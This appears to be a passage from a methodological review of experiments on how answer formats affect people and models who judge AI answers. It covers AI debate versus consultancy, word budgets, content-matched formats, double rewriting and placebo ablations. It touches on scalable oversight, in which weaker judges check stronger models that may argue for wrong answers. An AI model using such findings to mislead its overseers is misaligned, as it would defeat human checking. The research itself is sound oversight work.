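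By these figures, about 16 in every 100 consultancies went wrong at least partly because the judge never saw the evidence. In debates, the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of the mistakes, or about 8 in every 100 debates. A mistake could have more than one cause, so fixing these problems might not have corrected every one of these verdicts. Michael and colleagues similarly found that 52% of mistakes in human consultancies involved a failure to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

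### Equal words and unequal evidence

A word limit controls how much the judge reads but not who chooses the content. One writer chooses every quotation in a 900-word consultancy, whereas in a debate of the same length an opponent chooses half of them and has good reason to include what the first writer left out.

Suppose two models, with 150 words each, debate whether the dental practice can leave the contract immediately. The model arguing that it can will quote clause 9, and its opponent will quote clause 11, on overdue invoices. A consultant with 300 words to argue for leaving immediately could quote clause 9 in full, explain how notice works and point out that there is no exit fee. Both transcripts are 300 words long, but only the debate includes clause 11, which decides the question.

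Human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), but judges did worse with consultants. The important difference was probably which passages the judges saw, which a count of quoted characters does not measure.

The best objection to treating this as a confound is that the purpose of a debate is to find the decisive passage. An opponent who exposes hidden evidence is part of the format, so giving the consultant's judge the same passages would remove the benefit under study. The objection holds for someone choosing between the two formats for judges who cannot see the source, because that choice depends on the total effect, here the 10-point gain that Khan and colleagues found.

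But the objection does not show that arguing back and forth makes people better at judging evidence. If much of the gain comes from getting evidence to the judge, it should shrink when the judge already has the evidence. Parrish and colleagues' results fit this, and Zachary Kenton and colleagues also found smaller gains in 2024 where judges could see the material. Khan and colleagues had earlier used GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten standard benchmarks, where the judge knew as much as the debaters. Debate did worse than simply asking the model on nine of the ten. It also did not help when GPT-4 argued in front of a weaker judge, Claude 2.

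Missing evidence may not be the only reason for those failures. Khan and colleagues report that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer to a factual question, and that on very hard science questions the debaters didn't know enough to argue well. They also suspected that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments. Poor debaters and judges could make debate useless even if it helped people reason in other ways.

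Rebuttal may also help the judge without adding new quotations. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent could have refuted it but didn't. This would explain how debaters managed with less quotation than consultants. An ablation by Khan and colleagues gives more support to the evidence explanation, at least for model judges. The judge was most accurate when debaters and consultants could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The experts arguing for wrong answers benefited from writing freely. But in debates the quotations still came from two opposing writers, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the contest that selected it.

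### Fixed rounds and controversial claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judges had either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease. GPT-4o wrote the arguments and could cite both reliable and misleading sources, which the judges could not open. Both formats had three rounds, so a debate contained six speeches and a consultancy three. Their word counts would match only if the consultant's speeches were twice as long. Sessions in both formats took about 11 minutes on average.

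There were 448 sessions of each format. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Adding up the groups that Rahman and colleagues report gives a final accuracy in consultancies of 84% when the consultant argued for the truth, which is higher than in debates, and 37% when it argued for a falsehood.

The ranking of the two formats therefore depends on how often the consultant is right, which the study set close to 50%. If judges behaved the same way with a more honest consultant, consultancy would overtake debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. That is a large assumption, since judges would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, but the estimate shows how much of debate's advantage comes from the consultant arguing for the wrong side half the time.

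Fixed budgets also could not correct for differences between the judges in this comparison. The consultancies came first, with 68 judges, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, giving priority to those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had more careful and more practised judges. The two sets of judgements started at about the same accuracy, which suggests that the chosen judges did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may still have been better at using arguments. Assigning judges to formats at random would have prevented this.

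### One token budget on three datasets

Equal budgets can also mean different things on different questions. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (September 2026), Chen and Li asked two small language models whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, or was insufficient to decide. They gave the models up to either 256 or 2,048 tokens of evidence, adding whole pieces in rank order until the next would not fit.

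The three datasets were FEVER, which has claims to check against Wikipedia sentences; FEVEROUS, which also uses tables; and SciFact, which has scientific claims to check against research abstracts. The table gives the average share of the retrieved evidence that fitted, and the scores of one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the better of the two rankings.

| | Evidence shown at 256 tokens | Evidence shown at 2,048 tokens | Score at 256 tokens | Score at 2,048 tokens |
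|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 5% | 44% | 19.9 | 33.6 |
| FEVER | 30% | 100% | 48.6 | 46.7 |
| SciFact | 65% | 100% | 48.3 | 47.4 |

A right answer counts toward the score only when the evidence submitted with it is also adequate. SciFact calculates its score differently from the other two datasets, so scores should be compared only across a row. Eight times as many tokens raised the score by nearly 14 points on FEVEROUS, where the small budget had left out almost all the evidence. On the other two datasets the score fell slightly, although the model now received all the retrieved evidence. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern.

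A cap of 256 tokens is generous for SciFact but severe for FEVEROUS. If two answer formats were compared at that cap, a difference between them on FEVEROUS might mostly reflect which one had room for the one necessary table cell. This is less likely on SciFact, and averaging results across the datasets would hide that distinction.

A bigger budget also changed both the evidence that the model read and the evidence that counted towards its score. Chen and Li separated the two effects by scoring answers from one budget with the evidence from the other. On FEVEROUS, the better ranking's benefit to Qwen3-8B was 3.8 points greater with the larger budget, with the model's answers held fixed within each comparison. The evidence submitted for scoring accounted for 1.8 to 2.9 of those points, depending on which step they calculated first, and the changed answers accounted for the rest. Raising the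 budget for cited answers would create the same problem, because a longer answer can both persuade a judge and contain more citations that count towards the score.

The study is limited as evidence about judges because its two models are small and checked claims directly instead of checking another system's answer. Chen and Li had set a rule in advance for deciding whether the budget mattered across datasets, and their results did not meet it. The effect was clear only on FEVEROUS. They also tested only two budgets, so the results cannot show where extra evidence stops helping.

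### Accuracy at several budgets

A result at one cap can depend heavily on where the experimenter set it. Return to the numbered answer with five claims and 30 words of labels. If it keeps five claims at every length and says more about each, the share of words lost to labels falls as the cap rises:

| Cap | Words left for content | Loss compared with prose |
|---|---|---|
| 75 words | 45 | 40% |
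| 150 words | 120 | 20% |
| 300 words | 270 | 10% |
| 600 words | 570 | 5% |

The list could easily lose to prose at 75 words and beat it at 300, even if numbering works equally well at both lengths. Nolasque and colleagues found such a reversal between two systems that answered financial questions. If the number of claims grows with the word cap, the loss from labels stays at 20%, and any reversal would need another explanation.

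Khan and colleagues came close to measuring such a curve when they tested debate and consultancy over one to six rounds, with model judges on 400 questions. Debate worked best after one or two rounds. With more, accuracy held up for the strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, but fell for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Consultancy became more accurate with more rounds, because consultants arguing for wrong answers became less persuasive under questioning. The advantage of debate therefore depends on the number of rounds, and the main experiments used only three. The researchers chose three because it was the fewest that let debaters criticise each other and then respond. Each extra round also added words, so the test cannot separate the effect of more exchanges from that of a longer transcript.

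To measure how judges' accuracy changes with the length budget in each answer format, an experimenter would need to test the same questions at several caps and assign judges to caps and formats at random. The experimenter should plot accuracy against the average length that judges saw, because writers often stop short of the cap. The results should also include how much of the relevant evidence fitted under each cap, with separate curves for right and wrong answers. The model should write a new answer for each cap, because if one long answer were truncated, the results would depend mostly on what the model happened to put first.

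When judge accuracy is plotted against word budget for each format, the vertical gap between two curves shows how much more accurate judges are with one format at a given length. The horizontal gap shows how many words that format saves at a given accuracy. If judges reach 70% accuracy with 150 words of numbered claims but need 240 words of prose to match it, the list saves 90 words, whatever the reason. If one curve is higher at every budget, the choice of cap does not affect the ranking. If the curves cross, a developer should switch formats at the length where they cross.

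Testing two formats at four caps, with 400 judgements for each combination, would take 3,200 judgements, about half the number that Khan and colleagues collected from people. If the judgements are independent, this would be enough to detect a gap of roughly 9 points between the formats at any one cap.

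## The same content in different structures

Two answers of the same length can still make different claims. A matched-content design removes that difference but can be hard to carry out, because a language model that changes an answer's layout often changes other things too.

### From one answer to several formats

The experimenter starts with a single answer, such as the 260-word list for the cleaning contract, which has five claims and three quotations. The experimenter then breaks the answer down into a record with no layout of its own. The record contains one short sentence per claim, the quotations, a note of which claim each quotation supports, and the conclusion. If the answer is wrong, the record also includes the location of the mistake.

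A program or a model then writes every format from the record alone. It shouldn't see the contract, because it could add information from it. All the versions make the same five claims, so the prose version has to be much longer than the 120-word paragraph the model would have written by default.

Links between claims are hard to match across formats. A diagram can have an arrow from the overdue invoice to the suspended right to leave, while a paragraph might put the two facts in neighbouring sentences and leave the reader to connect them. If the record lists the link as a claim, the paragraph has to state it with a word like "because". If the record omits the link, the diagram can't have the arrow, and without arrows it is hardly a diagram. Listing the links seems better, but the prose in the experiment will then state more of its logic than ordinary prose does.

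An experimenter can make one record from the model's usual prose and another from its usual list, then write each record in both formats. This produces all four combinations of thin or rich content with prose or a list.

### Checking that the versions match

A model that writes from a record can still drop a claim or add one, so the experimenter has to compare claims in both directions. An invented audit of three versions of the contract answer might look like this:

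| | Prose | Numbered claims | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from the record | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claims not in the record | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quotations from the record | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Words of content | 235 | 230 | 195 |
| Words of labels | 0 | 30 | 15 |

The diagram omits the claim that the contract sets no exit fee. It also adds a claim, because an arrow runs straight from "invoice paid" to "may leave", which implies that the practice can leave as soon as it pays. A program that compared only the text would miss this addition because the arrow contains no words.

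People have to do at least part of the content comparison, and they should not know which format the experimenter expects to do best. Nobody should check two versions of the same answer, since they might fill in a missing claim from memory. If checkers list every claim they find, their lists could differ even when the content is the same, because claims are probably easier to pick out of a numbered list than a paragraph. It is safer to show the checker one claim at a time and ask whether the version states it, with some false claims mixed in to catch anyone who always says yes.

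Checking every version by hand is rarely practical in a large experiment, but a random sample is often enough. If 2% of the versions contain a mismatch, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

The worst mismatch in a study of checkability occurs when one version corrects the planted mistake. A judge who accepts that version is right, but the experimenter will score the verdict as an error. If answers end in a number, a program can confirm that every version still ends in the same wrong number. This check misses a version in which the model repaired a faulty step but kept the wrong final number, so someone also has to read the step itself.

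### Asking a model for each format separately

Skipping the record and asking a model for each format separately is much easier, but the model then answers the question again each time, and two studies from 2026 show that the answer may change.

In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave each model 31 short prompts with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree". Each model answered every prompt four times in ordinary chat and four times when asked to reply in JSON, a data format that programs read. When the prompt was to pick a word, the most common answer, "serendipity", made up 41% of answers in chat and 64% in JSON. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as its colour in chat but named it every time in JSON.

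The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so the request mostly pushed models towards answers that were already popular. Parikh also examined 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave an unusual answer in chat. When each model answered 20 more times in each format, JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of those cases, with a false alarm rate of about 10%. Among other data formats, XML had a similar overall effect, while YAML and CSV had no reliable effect. Asking for the answer in square brackets made the answers more varied.

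None of these prompts has a wrong answer, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about accuracy. But a model can also be liable to give either a right answer or a wrong one, such as "may leave after paying" or "may leave now", and a request for a particular layout could determine which one it gives.

In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately two small models that they had trained for the task turned customers' pizza orders into a form that a program can process. They wrote that form in six notations. A program can convert each notation back into the identical order, so the six are informationally equivalent. The table shows the larger model's results on 1,357 orders written by people, in four of the notations. A silent error is a well-formed order that isn't what the customer asked for, and a broken output is one that the program can't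 read. The model refused the remaining orders.

| Notation | Tokens | Right | Silent error | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets with full names | 44.3 | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% |
| Nested brackets with one-letter names | 32.3 | 75.2% | 17.4% | 3.3% |
| Symbols, as in "+cheese" | 11.3 | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Words, as in "extra cheese" | 10.9 | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% |

The last two notations have the same structure and nearly the same length, and differ only in whether a marker is a symbol or a word. The model's accuracy was 7.8 points higher with words. Shortening the names in the brackets to single letters lowered accuracy by 10.6 points. The kinds of mistakes also changed. With full-name brackets, the model silently mishandled an instruction such as "no onions" in 2.0% of orders, compared with 0.2% when it could write the instruction in words.

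Ahmed and colleagues trained the models on each notation separately, so a large general model that is only asked for a format may be affected less. Their results still show how separately generated answers can distort a comparison of checkability. Suppose a judge notices every broken output and half of the silent errors, whatever the notation. Leaving refusals aside, 10.9% of the bracketed outputs are wrong, and the judge catches 53% of them. Of the outputs in words, 9.1% are wrong, and the judge catches 75%. Words would appear much easier to check, although the judge is equally good at spotting each kind of error in both notations. Showing equal numbers of right and wrong answers would not remove this difference, because the wrong answers in each notation would still contain different proportions of broken outputs and silent errors.

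### Four versions of the same worked solutions

Zhou and colleagues, who studied how students check grade-school maths, avoided this problem by generating all four formats from the same record of each solution. They started with 500 worked solutions of four to seven steps. Fifty were right, and the other 450 each had a planted error of one of nine types, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted each solution into a record with tags for its facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables, and for any faulty step. The researchers wrote a fixed template for each format, and a second model combined the tagged records with the templates to produce 2,000 web pages.

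The study recruited 129 undergraduates, randomly assigned each to a format, and excluded four whose average times were very short or very long. With no time limit, each student judged one correct solution and one with each type of error, and had to name the faulty step in any solution they rejected.

| | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
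| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Accuracy on both verdicts and faulty steps was significantly higher with all three interactive versions than with plain text, though interactive text only narrowly reached significance (p = 0.047 for verdicts). Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive versions. According to the paper's abstract, the interactive versions led to faster responses, but none of the pairwise differences in time was significant. Times had a standard deviation of around 40 seconds, so a study of this size could hardly have detected a 7-second gain.

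The paper gives the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for the overall differences in verdicts, faulty steps and time. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce the same figures, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The main conclusions are based on the pairwise tests for verdicts and faulty steps, which have separate values.

### How well the four versions match

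The tags and templates kept the solutions themselves much more alike than separate requests would have. But only the interactive pages had the problem summary, the colours, a two-panel layout and buttons for moving through the steps.

The summary repeats facts from the question, so it gives an ideal reader no new information, but it saves a student some of the work of checking. If a solution uses 12 where the question has 15, a student with the summary can compare two short entries, while a student with plain text has to find the number in the question. A claim-by-claim audit would count the summary as an addition.

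The three interactive versions are more similar to one another than to plain text, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of structure. Interactive text and the diagram share the panels, summary, colours and step buttons, and differ mainly in whether the steps appear as sentences or as linked nodes. The diagram scored 5 points higher than interactive text, which scored 7 points higher than plain text although both use sentences. More than half of the 12-point gain from plain text to diagram therefore appeared while the steps were still written as sentences.

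The remaining 5-point difference may also be due to chance. Detecting a difference between 80.6% and 85.6% takes about 880 independent judgements per format. Zhou and colleagues had about 310 per format, and these were not fully independent because they came in sets of ten from the same student. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that diagrams add nothing.

The students also rated the features. Among those who used the diagram, 97% were neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time, compared with 82% of those who used interactive text and 57% of those who used pseudo-code. These ratings indicate what people liked. Measuring how each feature affected accuracy would require removing features one at a time.

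The second model is another weak point, because it wrote the 2,000 pages and Zhou and colleagues don't describe checking them against the tags. The templates limited what the model could change, but it could still have repaired planted errors more often in some formats than in others. Checking a sample of 150 pages from each format would probably have revealed a problem that affected 2% or more of a format's pages.

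Nine out of ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would judge 90% of them correctly. Asking students to find the faulty step partly corrects for this, because the same student, picking steps at random, would name the right one only about 19% of the time. The 19-point gain from plain text to diagram on this test must therefore come from students finding more errors or reporting them more easily. Step buttons might help with reporting, because a student going through the solution one step at a time always knows which step is on the screen.

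However, each format had only about 31 judgements of correct solutions, so if the diagram made students more suspicious of all solutions, this study would probably not have detected it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested each of the nine error types separately and found no significant difference between formats for any of them. They interpret the interactive versions' numerically higher scores as a sign that the benefit is general. But with about 31 students per format for each error type, the tests were too weak to show much, since detecting even the 12-point gap between plain text and the diagram takes about 170 judgements per format.

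### Adding highlights to identical text

The simplest way to match content is to keep the wording the same. Nguyen and colleagues did this by deleting the highlights from finished answers, so no one needs to check that the content matches. Their 63 students each judged ten answers without scratch paper, and the researchers dropped any judgment made in less than five seconds.

| | With highlights | Without |
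|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 47.3 | 62.4 |
| Accuracy on right answers | 84.5% (± 20.3) | 78.8% (± 28.3) |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.8% (± 30.1) | 72.2% (± 22.0) |

The figures after the ± signs are presumably standard deviations across students. If about half of the students were in each group, the 17-point loss on wrong answers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 30 points, so highlights probably did harm there. The 6-point gain on right answers has an interval from a loss of 6 to a gain of 18, and could easily be due to chance. The estimate that highlights raise overall accuracy once a model is right more than about 75% of the time depends on that gain. If highlights didn't help with right answers, they would lower overall accuracy however good the model was.

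Some of the mistakes that students missed suggest how highlights mislead. In one problem, fog takes 241 minutes to cover each 5 miles of a city 85 miles across. The model correctly found that there are 17 stretches of 5 miles, but gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights connect numbers in the answer to numbers in the question, and those numbers were correct. A student who took the highlights as a sign that someone had checked the answer had no reason to redo the multiplication.

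Deleting highlights works only because they are added to existing text, and no deletion can turn a paragraph into a diagram. The method also tests only text that a model wrote while marking facts, and the model might have written different sentences if it had not been marking them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured the effect of highlights on one kind of text, which is narrower than the effect of switching a system from ordinary answers to highlighted ones.

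### Text and graph from the same argument map

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared text and graphs in an online study of 204 people. For each question, GPT-5.4 first wrote an argument map of premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion, with links marking support or objection. The system then produced both the text and the graph from this map.

The graph improved calibration on verbal reasoning problems but worsened it on visual ones. Calibration here means how well people's trust in the AI matched whether it was right. The improvement on verbal problems was larger for harder questions and for people who scored higher on analytical thinking. However, people found the graph more demanding and less satisfying on verbal problems and more engaging on visual ones. An experimenter who only asked people which format they preferred would therefore have chosen the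 format with worse calibration for each task.

An argument map is already a graph, so text that a model writes from one may state more of the links between claims than ordinary text does. The study therefore probably compares a graph with unusually explicit text, which could make the graph's advantage on verbal problems look smaller than it would against ordinary text.

The two versions also differ in what people see at first. Each node of the graph displays a short label or a three-part phrase, such as "5am–6am, walking toward, Statue of Liberty", and the full sentence appears when the reader moves the pointer over the node. Wang and colleagues shortened the nodes because ten people who tried an early version complained that it felt like reading the text again. The graph contains all the content of the text, but a reader who never uses the pointer sees only a summary. A researcher who recorded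 pointer movements could work out how much of the content each person saw.

Content is hard to match across formats when brevity is part of a format's appeal. Filling every node of a graph with complete sentences would test the format unfairly, but leaving the nodes short makes the content different from that of the full text. A fair comparison might add a third version that presents the short phrases from the nodes as plain text. The difference between that version and the graph would come from structure, and the difference between it and the full text would come mainly from the shortening.

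A smaller experiment in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) kept the question and overall answer the same in every format, but not the supporting content. Eighteen graduate students answered questions about the reasoning of four language models, shown as twelve separate attempts with a vote count, as a graph that merged the attempts, or as a debate. Comprehension was 82% with the attempts, 82% with the graph and 79% with the debate, and none of the differences was significant. Students rated the graph 0.9 points less effortful than the attempts on a five-point scale.

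With 36 trials per format, the experiment could have detected only very large differences in comprehension. As a precaution, the people who wrote the answer options for the comprehension questions saw the attempts and the debate but never the graph. They could not have favoured the graph by asking about what it displayed best, and if the options favoured any format, it was probably one of the other two.

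### Rewriting twice

Researchers often ask a language model to rewrite existing answers in a new format. The model may change other things even when told not to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it has been asked to change. If judges prefer the rewritten answers, they may be responding to the better spelling.

Reber and colleagues studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. They wanted to know how much a score depends on one attribute of an answer, such as its length or how positive it sounds. Their solution is to rewrite each answer twice. The first rewrite changes the attribute and the second changes it back. The researchers then compare the two rewrites with each other and set the original aside:

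single rewrite: *R*(original) − *R*(rewrite)

double rewrite: *R*(rewrite of the rewrite) − *R*(rewrite)

Here *R* is the score. Both texts in the second comparison have been through the rewriting model, so both have corrected spelling and the effect of the corrections cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see" and scored −7.6. The model rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite began "It was great to see" and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives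 the correct effect of zero. Across many reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from it.

For real reward models, comparing the scores of long and short answers gave a much larger effect of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons.

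To apply this to output formats, an experimenter would have a model rewrite a prose answer as a list, then rewrite the list as prose, and compare judges' accuracy on the two rewrites. Suppose judges score 62% on the original prose, 74% on the list and 68% on the second prose version (invented figures). Accuracy on the list is 12 points higher than on the original prose, but only 6 points higher than on the second prose version. The other 6 points came from changes the model made when it wrote the list and kept when it turned the list back into prose, such as extra reasons or clearer wording.

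Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for typos but less so for formats. A model that turns prose into a list may add a reason to fill out a heading, and may drop two quotations when it turns the list back into prose. The lost quotations would then count in the list's favor. Comparing the claims in the two rewrites, as in the audit above, would reveal these changes.

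The second assumption is that the unwanted changes and the attribute affect the score separately, so their effects add up. This is probably not true of structure and content. Suppose a list adds 4 points to the score when the content is thin and 6 when it is rich. If the first rewrite makes thin content rich, the double rewrite will estimate the list's effect at 6 points, which is correct for the richer content but too high for the original prose.

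Judges' verdicts also raise a problem that scores do not. If the first rewrite corrects the mistake in a wrong answer, the second will probably keep the correction, and the experimenter will then be comparing two right answers while still counting them as wrong. Someone has to check after each rewrite whether the answer is still wrong. Kim and Lee trained their translator to preserve the solver's answer for a similar reason.

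The extra rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. They acknowledge that there is no objective standard for a good rewrite, so researchers still have to read the results and judge whether each rewrite changed what it was meant to change.

### Identical text and different beliefs

Even when two texts match perfectly in content, their readers may come away with different beliefs about things neither text mentions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied this problem in political science in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. They define two versions of a survey as information equivalent if both lead people to the same beliefs about every background feature of the scenario. Their definition depends on what readers actually assume, whereas Simon's informational equivalence concerns what a reader could work out from a text.

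Their main example is a survey of 3,080 Americans about a country building a nuclear weapon. Some read that the country was a democracy, others that it was not, and everyone said whether they would support attacking it. The researchers then asked about ten other features that the scenario did not mention, such as the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. People who read that the country was a democracy gave significantly different answers on all ten. They were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. A difference in support for an attack could therefore come from any of these beliefs.

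A layout can prompt similar assumptions. A judge who sees five numbered claims with quotations may assume that a careful system wrote them after reading the whole contract, and that nothing else in the contract matters. The same words in a paragraph might not suggest any of this. Assuming the list is complete is especially dangerous in the cleaning contract example, because an answer that leaves out clause 11 looks as complete as one that includes it.

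Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which are questions about features the experiment did not intend to change. In a format experiment, judges could estimate how often the system is right on other questions, or how many relevant clauses the answer left out. If these estimates differ between formats, judges have inferred something from the layout. If 50% of judges believe that the answer covers every relevant clause in one format and 60% believe it in the other, detecting the difference takes about 385 judges per format.

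They also tested three ways of preventing such inferences. Telling people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Describing the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on region, religion or wealth. Building chance into the story worked best. In this version, an assassin shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and the country became a dictatorship only if the president died, so readers had little reason to connect the type of government with anything else.

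The equivalent for output formats is to tell every judge that a coin toss decided the layout after the system had finished its answer. Judges who believe this should not take numbering as a sign that the answer was prepared carefully. Telling them how often the system is right would be simpler, but it would probably correct only their beliefs about its accuracy, not their assumption that the answer is complete.

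Telling people that chance decided their condition can also fail to keep their other beliefs the same. Dafoe and colleagues surveyed people about whether they would accept a demanding promotion if their employer provided childcare. They told everyone that a lottery allocated the childcare places, and told some people that they had won. Winners and losers still had somewhat different beliefs about the company, perhaps because the losers assumed that it offered very few places. Judges who hear about a coin toss might guess that the experiment is about layout and read more carefully than usual.

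Readers may infer things about the author from the format, and whether an experimenter should try to prevent this depends on the experiment's purpose. Real users will not be told that a coin toss decided the format, so their assumptions about a tidy list are part of the effect of switching formats. But they may stop making those assumptions after seeing enough tidy lists with mistakes. A gain from easier searching should last longer than one from a belief about the author.

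## Removing and adding parts of a format

To find out which feature of Zhou and colleagues' interactive pages helped students, an experimenter would have to run an ablation, changing one part of the page and leaving the rest alone. The part can be as small as a highlighted word or as large as a second model's opinion.

### Removal, addition and crossing

Suppose the numbered answer about the cleaning contract quotes clause 11 and also has a one-line warning to look for unpaid invoices. Either could alert a judge to the overdue invoice. These invented figures give judge accuracy for each combination:

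| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No quotation | 60% | 70% |
| Quotation | 72% | 73% |

An experimenter who starts from the full answer and removes one part at a time will find that the quotation is worth 3 points and the warning 1 point. Both look dispensable, but removing both costs 13 points. An experimenter who starts from the bare answer and adds one part at a time will find 12 points for the quotation and 10 for the warning, although together they add only 13. The two parts do much of the same work, and the interaction between them is

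73 − 72 − 70 + 60 = −9 points

This is also the gap between the removal figure and the addition figure for each part (3 − 12 and 1 − 10).

Parts can also depend on each other. A critique such as "claim 4 is wrong" is hard to use if the claims have no numbers, and the numbers may help little without the critique. Adding either part alone would then show no gain. Removing either one from the full format would lose the whole gain, so a removal test would credit the same gain to both parts.

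A factorial design tests every combination of parts, so it can measure the interactions between them. Two parts need four versions, three need eight and five need 32. The number of judgements needed doesn't grow in proportion, because every judgement contributes to the estimate for every part. With three parts and 1,600 independent judgements, each of the eight versions gets 200, and the average effect of a part compares the 800 judgements that included it with the 800 that did not. Removing one part at a time needs only four versions, but each comparison is between two groups of 400. At around 70% accuracy and by the usual standards, the factorial design can detect an average effect of about 6 points and the one-at-a-time design about 9. Interactions are harder to detect, and the same factorial design could detect one between two parts only if it were at least about 13 points.

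Some combinations make no sense, such as a rebuttal with no critique to rebut, so experimenters often have to leave cells empty.

### Replacing a part with a placebo

Removing a quotation also shortens the answer and makes it look less well supported. An experimenter can separate these effects from the effect of the quotation's content by replacing the quotation with a placebo, a passage of equal length that lacks the content under test. In the contract answer, the experimenter could replace clause 11 with a clause about who holds the keys or with a sentence that restates the claim above it.

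Suppose judges accept 50% of wrong answers with no quotation, 58% with an irrelevant quotation and 45% with the real one. An ordinary ablation, which compares only the first and last conditions, would show that the quotation reduces wrong acceptances by 5 percentage points. Including the irrelevant quotation as a placebo shows that the presence of a quotation raises wrong acceptances by 8 points and that the real quotation's content lowers them by 13.

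Placebo text can affect the result. A judge who notices that a quotation is irrelevant may start to distrust the whole answer, and a restatement may help a reader who missed the claim the first time. Testing both kinds of placebo would show whether the result depends on which one is used.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, included a placebo condition in a study that used language models as judges. A statistical model forecast one household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 explained each forecast in at most 200 words. The same two language models then acted as judges on five tasks. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any task but raised the judges' stated confidence. From the placebo condition, the researchers concluded that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. In a task that required judges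 to flag forecasts made from unusual inputs, explanations made them less likely to do so.

Their first experiment is less informative about explanations than the number of judgements (720) suggests. Judges had to say how large the error in each forecast was, using four categories:

| Shown with the forecast | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Input data only | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| Plus each input's contribution | 38.3% | 3.41 |
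| Plus the forecaster's past accuracy | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| Plus both | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| Plus both and the explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

Of the 60 forecasts, 29 belonged in the same category, so always choosing that category would have scored 48%, more than any group in the table. Judges who do worse than a constant guess may not be able to use any explanation. Most of the rise in confidence came when judges saw both kinds of data, before they saw the explanation, and the further rise with the explanation was not significant. The explanation made the last version longer than the others, so this experiment did not match lengths.

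Lukassen and colleagues deliberately omitted some conditions. They never showed the explanation without the data, because the explanation repeated the data in prose and would have leaked it. Its effect as a substitute for the data is therefore unknown, although readers without statistical training would use it that way.

### Debate with a critic who can agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal examined the parts of a debate format. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic, a second copy of the same model, says whether the solution is right and why. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges the solution. In the comparison format, consultancy, the proposer defends its solution alone.

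The proposer defends its own answer and the critic is free to agree, so neither has to argue for something it would reject, unlike the debaters in most earlier experiments. The judge can also see the whole problem and solution, so the critic cannot win by revealing hidden passages.

The researchers tested four formats, which together cross the critic with the later speeches:

| | No later speeches | Later speeches |
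|---|---|---|
| No critic | Answer alone | Consultancy |
| Critic | Answer and one critique | Full debate |

The formats shared the same solution wherever possible, so in general no format could do better just because its solution was better. Their lengths were not matched, because each speech had a fixed length budget but a debate has two speakers, which gives the judge more to read.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests to decide whether a program was right, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce a new grid exactly. The score was macro-F1. For the verdict "right" and the verdict "wrong" separately,

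F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of those verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the answers that deserve the verdict and receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Blind acceptance scores badly on this measure: if 74% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

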